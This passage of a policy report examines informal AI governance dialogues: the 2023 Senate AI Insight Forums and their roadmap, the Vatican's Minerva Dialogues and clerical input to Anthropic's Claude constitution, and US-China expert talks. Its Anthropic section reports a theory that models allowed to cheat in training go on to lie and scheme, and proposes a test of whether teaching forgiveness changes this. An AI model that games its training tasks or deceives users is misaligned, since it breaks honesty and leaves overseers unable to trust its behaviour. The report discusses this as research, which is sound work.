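The hosts counted more than 150 experts across the nine forums. Their participant list has 174 entries covering 169 people, because five came twice. The press reported 22 guests at the opening forum, while the hosts' list has 31 names because nine organisations had two people there. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates. Miller estimated that about 60 per cent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. The rest included the heads of three labour organisations and two civil rights groups, and Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit algorithms.

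Later guest lists were more mixed. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (in which Miller includes think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum represented unions. But the national security forum leaned heavily towards companies that sell to the Pentagon. Its 21 guests included representatives of two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Guests spent little time discussing whether the government should increase its spending on military AI.

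Nobody published a full attendance record for senators. The figures below combine Miller's lists with what guests told VentureBeat about the second forum and what one guest told Lazzaro about the seventh (*2023’s most pleasant surprise*, 2023).

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Senators and staff reported present for at least part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 (31 listed) | More than 65 senators |
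| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | About 20 senators, including the hosts, and 60 staff |
| 1 November | Workforce; high-impact uses | 15; 16 | No count |
| 8 November | Elections; privacy and liability | 18; 16 | 11 senators besides the hosts, over both forums |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 senators besides the hosts, and about 80 staff |
| 6 December | AI risks | 17 | 2 senators besides the hosts |
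| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 senators besides the hosts |

Two-thirds of the Senate attended the session with celebrity guests. Only two senators besides the hosts are on record as attending the session most relevant to oversight, which covered how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Staff attendance fell less, which may matter more because staff do most of the drafting.

### Constructive, closed and short of time

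Guests with very different politics described the discussions as useful. Evan Smith, who runs a supply-chain company, told VentureBeat that the senators at the second forum were constructive and acted in good faith. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, was also encouraged. Mike Capps, a software executive at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators' questions were strong and well informed. He credited the closed doors, which kept people from performing for television. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected the opening forum to be "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

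Other senators objected to the format. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why the hosts had barred the press. She also complained to reporters, including Michigan Public (2023), that senators had to sit and ask no questions. Schumer had intended this, saying in July that he wanted the experts to talk to one another while senators and staff "just listen", according to VentureBeat. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend. He told The Washington Times (2023) that the event was "a giant cocktail party" for big technology companies, and in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023) he rejected the idea that monopolists would share their wisdom about how to regulate them.

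The ban on questions was a flaw in the opening forum. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out that prepared remarks by chief executives do little for legislators who need a chance to ask basic questions without looking ignorant, which is the main benefit a closed room can offer them. The hosts seem to have dropped the ban later, since Capps praised the senators' questions in November.

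Lack of time was a more lasting problem. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the forum on high-impact uses, said that two hours for sixteen guests left no chance to answer bankers who had talked at length about the benefits of AI in lending. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. A loose format favours confident speakers, though there is no transcript from which to measure the effect.

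Hearings also gave industry a prominent place. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, lists three witnesses at the first hearing: Sam Altman of OpenAI, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry. But these hearings were public, so anyone could watch Marcus and Altman answer the same senators.

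### The roadmap

The hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024. Their most definite recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, and they asked for emergency funding to close the gap. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had chaired and which reported in 2021. The forums gave it broader backing. The hosts recorded that every guest at the innovation forum supported it, including the head of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and an official of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

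In their roadmap, the senators mostly asked committees to consider oversight measures. They favoured rules based on what an AI system can do, while some guests had proposed thresholds based on computing power or categories based on use. They asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, to support standards for commercial AI audits, and to consider whether developers' liability for harm needed clarifying. They urged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, but proposed no penalty for companies that did. The roadmap includes no new regulator, no deadline and no threshold at which duties would begin.

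At the opening forum, Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. In the roadmap's summary of that day, the guests agreed that government had an important role "in fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". Few people would dispute either statement, but the show of hands would have been more useful to a senator who wanted to cite the forum in support of binding rules.

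### Three requests and what became of them

The written statements and interviews make it possible to compare what particular guests asked for with what the hosts wrote.

Chris Lewis heads Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for consumers on technology policy. He asked the privacy forum for a regulatory framework that included a comprehensive federal privacy law. He told Miller that the law should rest on civil rights protections and data minimisation, which limits companies to collecting the personal data they need. He also argued for an expert regulator of digital platforms. The hosts endorsed a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed data minimisation first among the issues it should cover. They left civil rights off that list and did not take up his proposal for a regulator. The overlap is only weak evidence that Lewis influenced them, because a House committee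 had approved a privacy bill with large bipartisan support in 2022, and Lewis himself was urging Congress to bring it back.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned that some AI products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anybody. He suggested requiring companies to disclose how well their systems perform, and said lawmakers should consider minimum performance requirements for especially consequential decisions. In their roadmap, the senators wrote that regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce existing law, and that committees might, if necessary, impose case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses, including testing. They did not mention a standard that a product would have to meet. Under their approach, a company could test its hiring software, find that it does not work, and keep selling it unless existing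 law forbade that.

The ACLU warned in its statement against a two-tier system in which most agencies would face robust safeguards while the military and intelligence services had "sweeping exemptions". Patrick Toomey, who represented the group at the national security forum, wanted Congress to set enforceable limits before agencies came to depend on flawed systems. The hosts recommended more money for military AI, including secure and trustworthy software for autonomy in Defense Department systems. They also asked committees to assess whether parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons should become law, which was the closest they came to Toomey's request, but they did not discuss the exemptions.

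In these cases the senators kept the request that already had support in both parties, softened the one that would have stopped companies selling some products, and dropped the one that would have constrained the security agencies. Three examples can't establish a pattern across more than a hundred statements. But the statements are public, so a researcher could compare all of them with the roadmap to find out whether requests from industry fared better.

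### The shadow report

Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM and a guest at the opening forum, welcomed the roadmap. Most civil society groups did not, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had found the innovation forum positive, compared the roadmap to a student's paper recycled to get a passing grade. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a guest at the elections forum, called the roadmap a treadmill. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in it, two of them in the appendix. Schumer told Roll Call (2024) that the document balanced innovation and risk.

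Five days after the roadmap, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, and 52 other organisations and advocates published a rival document, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. It contains policy proposals and a decade of research on harms from AI, and covers several subjects the senators largely passed over. In a passage quoted by Axios (2024), it argues that a legislative process led by industry is bound to fail the public. It calls for any future process to begin with civil society and to give "meaningful power" to representatives of affected communities.

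The senators did consult civil society, which supplied over a third of the guests at the first six forums. Critics have a stronger case about power, because guests had no vote on the roadmap and no right to add a dissent. The hosts could hear a civil rights lawyer at length and then reduce the argument to a sentence acknowledging that "some have concerns". A published minority statement would have addressed part of this complaint while keeping the discussion private.

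### From roadmap to law

According to Lawfare, Schumer told critics that he had never meant the roadmap to produce legislation, only to inform the committees. He hoped they would send bipartisan bills to the floor by the end of 2024. This fits his 2023 promise that committees would do the drafting, but fits less well with his November 2023 forecast that legislation would take "months, not days, not years".

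The Congress of 2023–24 ended without passing a comprehensive privacy law or the CREATE AI Act, which the roadmap had endorsed and which would have given researchers shared computing power. It also did not pass any of the three bills on AI in elections that a Senate committee took up on the day the roadmap came out.

The clearest match between the roadmap and a later statute is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The hosts had supported considering such legislation, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, who introduced the bill with Senator Ted Cruz, had attended forums on at least three days. But teenage victims and Melania Trump campaigned publicly for the bill, and it could plausibly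 have passed without the forums. The act also regulates the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, but not AI developers.

Frontier AI returned to the agenda in 2026. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which reduced its support among safety advocates and some Democrats.

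Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax. In the Senate, Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, were still working on a successor to a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced systems.

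*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test the models | Main demands on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
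| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. That improves the bills' chances, though Trump could veto them.

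Little in these proposals can be traced to the forums. The roadmap raised testing before release and commercial audits, but so did many other documents. None of the five lead sponsors was a senator in 2023 (Schiff was still in the House), and the hosts had invited only senators and Senate staff. Hawley, who boycotted the opening forum, worked on AI through the public hearings that he and Blumenthal ran. The forums are more likely to have influenced the Thune–Klobuchar bill, since Klobuchar attended several, but her attendance doesn't show that anything she heard there changed the text.

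### Education or delay

Supporters can say that the forums were meant to teach senators about AI and did so, but the evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who liked the forums. Even Public Knowledge, which disliked the roadmap's priorities, acknowledged that the forums were important in educating policymakers. People who attended, or whose clients did, told Axios at the end of 2023 that the forums had helped and had brought together people who would not normally meet. But nobody tested what senators knew before and after. Capps met well-informed senators at the seventh forum, but they may have been the ones who already cared enough to come. The forums also had no comparison group, unlike experiments that researchers have run on whether information changes what legislators do.

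Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Miller and Hendrix that the forums "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that Congress already had plenty of evidence and proposals, and that the forums diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. The dates give this some support. Hawley and Blumenthal had published an outline of a licensing law for advanced AI days before the first forum. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's timetable, had told committee chairs to develop proposals after hearing from the forums, and the roadmap then took another five months. By then an election was approaching and little of the legislative year was left.

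The delay could have prevented a law, though, only if some bill had been close to passing. A bill would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and a majority in a Republican House, and no frontier AI bill is known to have come near that in 2023 or 2024. Committees also kept working during the forums, and the first Thune–Klobuchar bill dates from November 2023. Congress passed no frontier AI law in the more than two years after the roadmap, which suggests that partisan disagreement and the administration's hostility to regulation were bigger obstacles than Schumer's schedule.

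The forums probably delayed some committee work by several months, and they gave senators who were in no hurry a respectable reason to wait. The claim that they stopped a law is much weaker. The claim that they helped prepare for one is also much weaker, because the strongest bills in December 2026 came from people who had not been invited.

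## The Minerva Dialogues between the Vatican and technology companies

Since 2016 the Vatican has held yearly closed meetings in Rome, the Minerva Dialogues, where people from the technology industry discuss AI with clergy and Catholic scholars. Technology executives accept its invitations even though the Vatican, unlike the hosts of the Senate forums, cannot pass laws on AI. The name seems to come from the venue, the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva, in whose convent a Church tribunal forced Galileo in 1633 to renounce his belief that the Earth circles the Sun.

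Any influence the dialogues have had on AI oversight should appear in what the participants' institutions later published. The most likely places are the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), the text in which the developer Anthropic describes the intended character of its Claude models, and Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026).

### Who comes and what they discuss

Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest and former investment banker, helped found the dialogues. He sought out Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, in California, and Hoffman has since recruited other executives. Elias Wachtel reported on the meetings for The Atlantic in April 2026 and named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott, who arranged Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, among the other guests. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan of the University of Notre Dame has also attended. According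 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, participants have included Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley.

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), Francis welcomed scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers from the world of technology, and Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists from the Church. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also met Francis, but in private audiences, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026).

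The little that outsiders know about how a session runs comes mostly from the few guests who have talked to reporters. Hoffman says the Catholic participants don't try to convert anyone and often just ask questions. He remembers a discussion of whether courts could eventually trust AI to sentence criminals. He thought AI might make better judges than people if the technical problems were solved. A Catholic participant asked, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?"

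A lower error rate does not settle that question, because if defendants have such a right, even a perfectly accurate machine would violate it. Francis raised both kinds of objection in 2023. He warned that prejudice can contaminate the data behind algorithmic judgments, a problem that better engineering might fix. He also said that algorithms must not exclude mercy or the hope that people can change, a concern that better data would not address. Hoffman did not date the exchange, so it could have influenced the pope's speech or echoed it.

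In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport retells Sullivan's account of a closed Vatican meeting on AI ethics in the autumn of 2025, which may have been that year's session of the Minerva Dialogues. The day began with an optional Mass, where Sullivan was surprised to see a technology leader who was not Catholic. He told her that he was building something that would change life and wanted to keep in touch with what people had always cared about.

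### What each side wants

The Church gets early warning of new technology. Green says that around ten years ago executives told Pope Francis that AI was going to be big, and that Francis then set people to work on it. He sent Bishop Paul Tighe, now secretary of the Vatican's Dicastery (department) for Culture and Education, to follow up. Tighe became a kind of ambassador to the industry and spoke at its conferences.

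The Church has lost moral authority in the West because of falling attendance and the sexual abuse crisis, and Wachtel found that some Catholic leaders also see AI as a chance to regain it. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an adviser to Leo, said of the Church's role, "We don't want to impose; we only propose."

Technology leaders say they come for advice. Hoffman thinks that without views like the Church's, technologists risk becoming "solipsistic and narcissistic". Sullivan has heard some of them treat Catholicism as a stand-in for what ordinary people worry about. A survey would measure those worries more reliably than a cardinal could, but the sentencing question shows why an executive might want someone who can argue back.

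Companies also have an interest in public trust and in good relations with the small leadership of a church of 1.4 billion people. The suspicion that they attend for publicity fits papal audiences better than it fits the dialogues, at least before May 2026, because the dialogues are closed and Schmidt and Scott have said little about attending.

### *Antiqua et Nova*

Tighe's department and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith jointly issued *Antiqua et Nova*. *Antiqua et Nova* examines AI in education, health care, work, social relations and war, and warns against lethal autonomous weapons. According to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, it invokes subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to handle them, and calls for several levels of society to share in regulation. Under that principle, a school could decide how its pupils use chatbots, while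 limits on weapons would need agreement between governments. In an interview reproduced as the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Bishop Tighe*, Tighe presented the document as a contribution to the debate, not the final word.

*Antiqua et Nova* has one direct link to the dialogues, a citation of Francis's 2023 address to the participants. It adopts the test he gave them for new technologies, which is whether they help people respect human dignity. But Francis was telling his guests what the Church believed, so the citation is not evidence that a technologist changed anybody's mind. Tighe had talked with engineers and executives for years and could have brought what he learned to the drafting, though this is an inference from the positions he held.

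### The Catholic contributors to Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it listed Green, Tighe and Brendan McGuire among the outside commenters. McGuire is a parish priest in Silicon Valley with graduate training in computer science and mathematics.

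According to Religion News Service, they became involved after a colleague emailed Charles Camosy, a theologian at the Catholic University of America, in October 2025 to introduce Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder. Olah, an atheist who leads the company's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was "looking for Catholic voices". Camosy contacted Green, who visited Anthropic with McGuire in December. *The Vatican's Man Inside Anthropic* (2026) credits the local clerics and ethicists with more of the initiative, saying they were already looking for contacts in the industry. It adds that Tighe joined a visit in January, and that McGuire answered Olah's draft with a 28-page commentary. McGuire described it as less a technical critique than wisdom from medieval mystics on knowing and not knowing.

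Anthropic received religious advice, and Olah told Wachtel that Catholic thought had informed some of the company's ethical commitments. It is harder to say how much the advice changed the constitution. Readers would need the draft and McGuire's commentary to see which passages changed, and only weeks passed between the December visit and publication.

Olah's theory is that a model works out during training what sort of character it is, and that if developers let it cheat, it concludes that it is immoral and goes on to lie and scheme. McGuire suggested to him that Claude be taught the Catholic view that good people can sin and be forgiven, so that one bad act need not define them. Some of the roughly 15 Christian leaders who met Anthropic's programmers in April 2026 discussed a similar idea, modelled on confession. Green argues that internet text contains so little forgiveness that a model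 trained on it may not learn that forgiveness is possible.

Olah was considering the idea in April. Anthropic could test it by training two copies of a model on the same flawed tasks, teaching only one about mercy, and comparing how often each later deceives users. The copy taught about mercy might deceive users less, but it might also cheat more freely because it expects forgiveness.

The Minerva Dialogues played little part in making this connection. Green and Tighe both took part in them, but Green recalls in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that they first met in April 2019, when Tighe came to Santa Clara for a meeting of Chinese and Western scholars. Olah reached Green through Camosy. The dialogues may have helped more generally by giving a few churchmen years of practice talking with engineers.

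This kind of advice also falls short of oversight. Anthropic chose the commenters and could ignore them, and they had no way to check whether Claude follows the constitution.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, with more authority than a document from Vatican departments. Leo XIV signed his first on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. On 25 May 2026, Leo XIV became the first pope to present an encyclical in person. Olah was the only speaker at the presentation from an AI company.

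At a panel reported by Calande (2026) in *Are we building Babel or Jerusalem?*, Green said the encyclical "takes together all that listening" that began when executives approached Francis. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Magnifica Humanitas*, Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology ethics, also traces a decade of preparation back to the first Minerva meeting. Neither man identifies a passage that came out of the dialogues. The link between the dialogues and Olah's invitation is weaker still. *The Vatican's Man Inside Anthropic* presents Olah's appearance as the product of years of dialogue and states as certain that his talks with Green and McGuire brought him to the organisers' attention, but it acknowledges that no one knows how the invitation reached him.

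Leo would probably have written about AI anyway. Two days after his election in 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because AI amounted to another industrial revolution. He could also draw on many other contacts with the industry. Microsoft and IBM had helped the Vatican produce the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. In 2024, Salobir and the French embassy to the Holy See set up a forum for closed talks between companies and Vatican officials.

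POLITICO's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026) describes the last months before publication as a period of quiet lobbying. On 29 April, policy staff from Google, Amazon and Meta briefly met Leo, then spent hours discussing child protection with the Vatican's head of communications. In early May, George Osborne of OpenAI discussed the future of work with Tighe at an event the American embassy organised. These meetings came too late to reshape the 42,000-word text that Leo signed in mid-May. But the April group sent a summary to the French minister for AI to inform discussions at the G7, so its most direct effect may have been on French policy.

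### Leo's text and the companies' positions

McLellan (2026) reports in *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* that Leo called for governments to regulate AI companies and condemned the concentration of digital power. Leo wrote of "disarming" AI, which includes giving up the idea that its development is a race, and suggested that developers pause. Speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar highlighted his comments on children, deepfakes, and the poorly treated workers who mine minerals or label violent material for AI systems. Green explained that the Church supplies principles and expects people who know the details to turn them into law. Legislators would still have to decide who tests a model and what happens if it fails.

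The encyclical goes against much of what the industry wants. Many American technology executives oppose new regulation, and some had just helped persuade President Trump to postpone an executive order on AI. Leo also attacked transhumanism, which he defined as the pursuit of a human-machine hybrid, whereas Altman has said he would love to upload his mind to a computer.

Leo's views are closer to Anthropic's. The company had given $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, and had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This similarity is poor evidence that Anthropic influenced the pope, because *Antiqua et Nova* had warned against autonomous weapons a year before the company's refusal.

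The two sides disagree about what AI models are. Leo's encyclical does not leave the question open. He wrote that people must not equate this kind of intelligence with human intelligence. Olah (2026) said in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* that his team finds internal states in the models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant and asked the Church to keep thinking about it.

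### Whether the Church compromises itself

Some Catholics refuse to work with large technology companies, and others think the Church has been too hopeful about AI. Michael Hanby, who teaches at the Catholic University of America, rejects Francis's description of AI as above all a tool, because AI shapes its users in ways they do not always choose. He worries that people will hand over reflection and friendship to chatbots. On this view, the dialogues start from the wrong question, since they are about how to build AI well, while the harm may come from living with it.

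Salobir replies that opposing AI achieves nothing. He told Wachtel, "You can disagree with the rain, but you will still be wet." The comparison is bad because companies decide what to build and governments can forbid it. It is also hard to reconcile with an encyclical whose author wants the industry to change direction. Salobir himself has ties to the industry, as he chairs the executive committee of a foundation whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm.

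Cupich makes a better case: he concedes that companies could manipulate the relationship, but thinks the Church should stay in it and try to persuade them. McGuire, who is Irish, told Crux that people in Northern Ireland used to treat anyone who talked to the enemy as an enemy, and that peace required such talks. He said that companies had asked for a partnership and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible."

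Churchmen risk softening their criticism to keep their access. The encyclical is some evidence against this, as Leo sharply criticised AI companies in it even though one of them helped him launch it. What clergy say privately in Minerva sessions is harder to judge.

### Borrowed legitimacy

Critics of Olah's appearance called it "pope-washing", or using the pope's good name to distract from a company's conduct. Anthropic was reportedly about to sell shares to the public, and some estimates valued it at about $900 billion. It had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it trained its models on pirated books. Harris welcomed the company's interest in ethics but called the unease valid. He feared the event would seem to endorse building superintelligent AI so long as its makers can understand its thinking, even though nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

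A Vatican official told reporters that there was only one place, that inviting one company did not mean rejecting the others, and that the Vatican would take the criticism. McGuire defended the choice by saying that about 60 of the world's roughly 100 interpretability engineers work at Anthropic. Even if his rough figures are right, they are a reason to consult Anthropic's researchers but do not explain why no independent critic of the company shared the stage with Olah.

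Camosy thinks instead that Olah lends the pope credibility, because his presence would make Silicon Valley take the pope seriously. Both could be true, since each side can lend the other a reputation it lacks. Olah said at the event that every leading AI lab, including his own, faces incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for outsiders who would tell the labs when they are failing. Such statements are unusual for an executive, but this one didn't commit Anthropic to anything.

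The relationship has already brought Anthropic practical support. In March 2026 Camosy led a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists who filed a court brief supporting the company in its dispute with the Pentagon. They argued that its position fit the Church's moral vision, and they might well have backed any company that took the same stand. But advisers who have defended a company in court will find it harder to convince others that they are critical of it.

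Green has seen corporate interest in ethics fade before. Around 2018, he and his colleagues wrote ethics materials with Google and other companies, but the work did not always seem to make a difference. He thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that responses across the industry depend on each company's people and culture, and that "a lot of the times, it just comes down to the bottom line".

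### Silicon Valley's response

Technology leaders in Silicon Valley largely dismissed the encyclical as out of touch with the most advanced AI, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Pope Leo preaches to the Brussels choir*. The head of an aerospace company called it a "bad take", and Trump's former AI adviser questioned giving governments more power over AI. The European Commission, which already had an AI law to enforce, embraced the encyclical. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible accused Olah of betraying the field.

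Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, said, however, that people he had talked to at leading AI labs were thinking seriously about how to apply Leo's principles. These are probably the people most willing to talk to a priest, and the executives who mock the pope are the most likely to be quoted, so neither group tells us much about the engineers in between. But if ten years of dialogue had persuaded the whole industry, the encyclical should have had a warmer reception. The meetings were small, and perhaps nobody should have expected them to influence anyone beyond the executives who came.

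*Rerum Novarum* also took time to affect the law. Its influence on American wages depended on people like John Ryan, a priest who helped write one of the country's first minimum-wage laws. *Magnifica Humanitas* has so far led to at least one more meeting, held later in 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, where Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and AI experts called for a ban on the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and control. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security researcher who attended, said the experts struggled with one another's vocabulary and spent less time on the pope's wording than on an old dispute over whether to abolish nuclear weapons or make them safer.

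## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western AI experts

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons privately for years before the Castel Gandolfo meeting, in a Track II dialogue like those Pugwash held during the Cold War. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the dialogue's organisers believe they helped bring about the agreement. In a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements about extreme risks from AI.

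### Why governments leave room for outsiders

US and Chinese officials met to discuss AI only once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that the meeting identified areas of risk but produced no significant results. On the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

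Diplomats also find it hard to separate AI from older disputes. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that if governments added AI to existing nuclear talks, disagreements over other matters could block discussion of AI. Russia, for example, has repeatedly refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine.

People outside government can try out a compromise without committing anyone to it. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, says such talks give governments "total deniability". A ministry can adopt an idea or disown it. He adds that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. He says unofficial talks may supply better ideas, but does not claim that they have better access than diplomats.

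### How Brookings and Tsinghua run their talks

At a forum in Beijing in July 2019, Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. The two institutions held their first dialogue that October. Each chooses its own team, so it can pick people its government will listen to. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, has led the American side. The Tsinghua centre draws on more than 20 experts, who also meet among themselves. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks. The teams meet in third countries and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026.

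Several participants explained their methods in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, said this eased the pressure, and that dinners and private conversations built trust that lasted when the meetings moved online during the pandemic.

Early on, each side wrote memos about the ways AI systems fail. Meserole thinks these were among the teams' most useful work. If American planners believe China does not understand the flaws in military AI, they may expect it to deploy unsafe weapons early and may feel pressure to rush their own. A Chinese memo describing the same flaws gives them less reason to rush.

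Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without saying which country owned it. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. This gives the exercise an advantage over the simulated negotiation at the Ashby Workshops, because the Chinese players could correct American guesses about China. The scenarios each side proposed also showed Schneider what that side feared most.

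The US and Chinese teams spent years on a glossary. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", and compared the definitions their governments had published instead of negotiating common ones. Common definitions might have hidden the disagreement the teams were trying to find.

Participants disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking on most tasks. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said in January 2025 that current methods would not lead to AGI, while Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, described a fierce debate within China. Schneider thought the more urgent question was when leaders would believe a system was capable enough to make strategic decisions for them.

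Xiao said the teams had achieved their original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but that political tension had limited their progress and new sanctions made meetings harder. Her evidence is the experience of people who kept attending. The organisers have published no survey of what participants believed at the start.

Besides Brookings and Tsinghua, another group held talks in Thailand in the same month as the official Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes its members as influential experts with close government ties. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By September 2026, there was an informal network of such talks at think tanks and universities, according to NPR's *When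 Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

### Five statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have a more public aim. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started them in 2023. The scientists talk privately, then sign a statement. At several meetings they have also presented their statement to officials or other policymakers. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now organises the series.

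| Meeting | Participants besides the founders | Central demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; a former head of the British government's AI office | Register powerful models, audit their developers and shut down systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying; the head of the developer Zhipu AI | Five specific red lines |
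| Venice, September 2024 | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Tino Cuéllar, then head of Carnegie | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton; Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for deceptive AI, and red lines whose observance can be verified |
| London, April 2026 | Other AI researchers and governance experts | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

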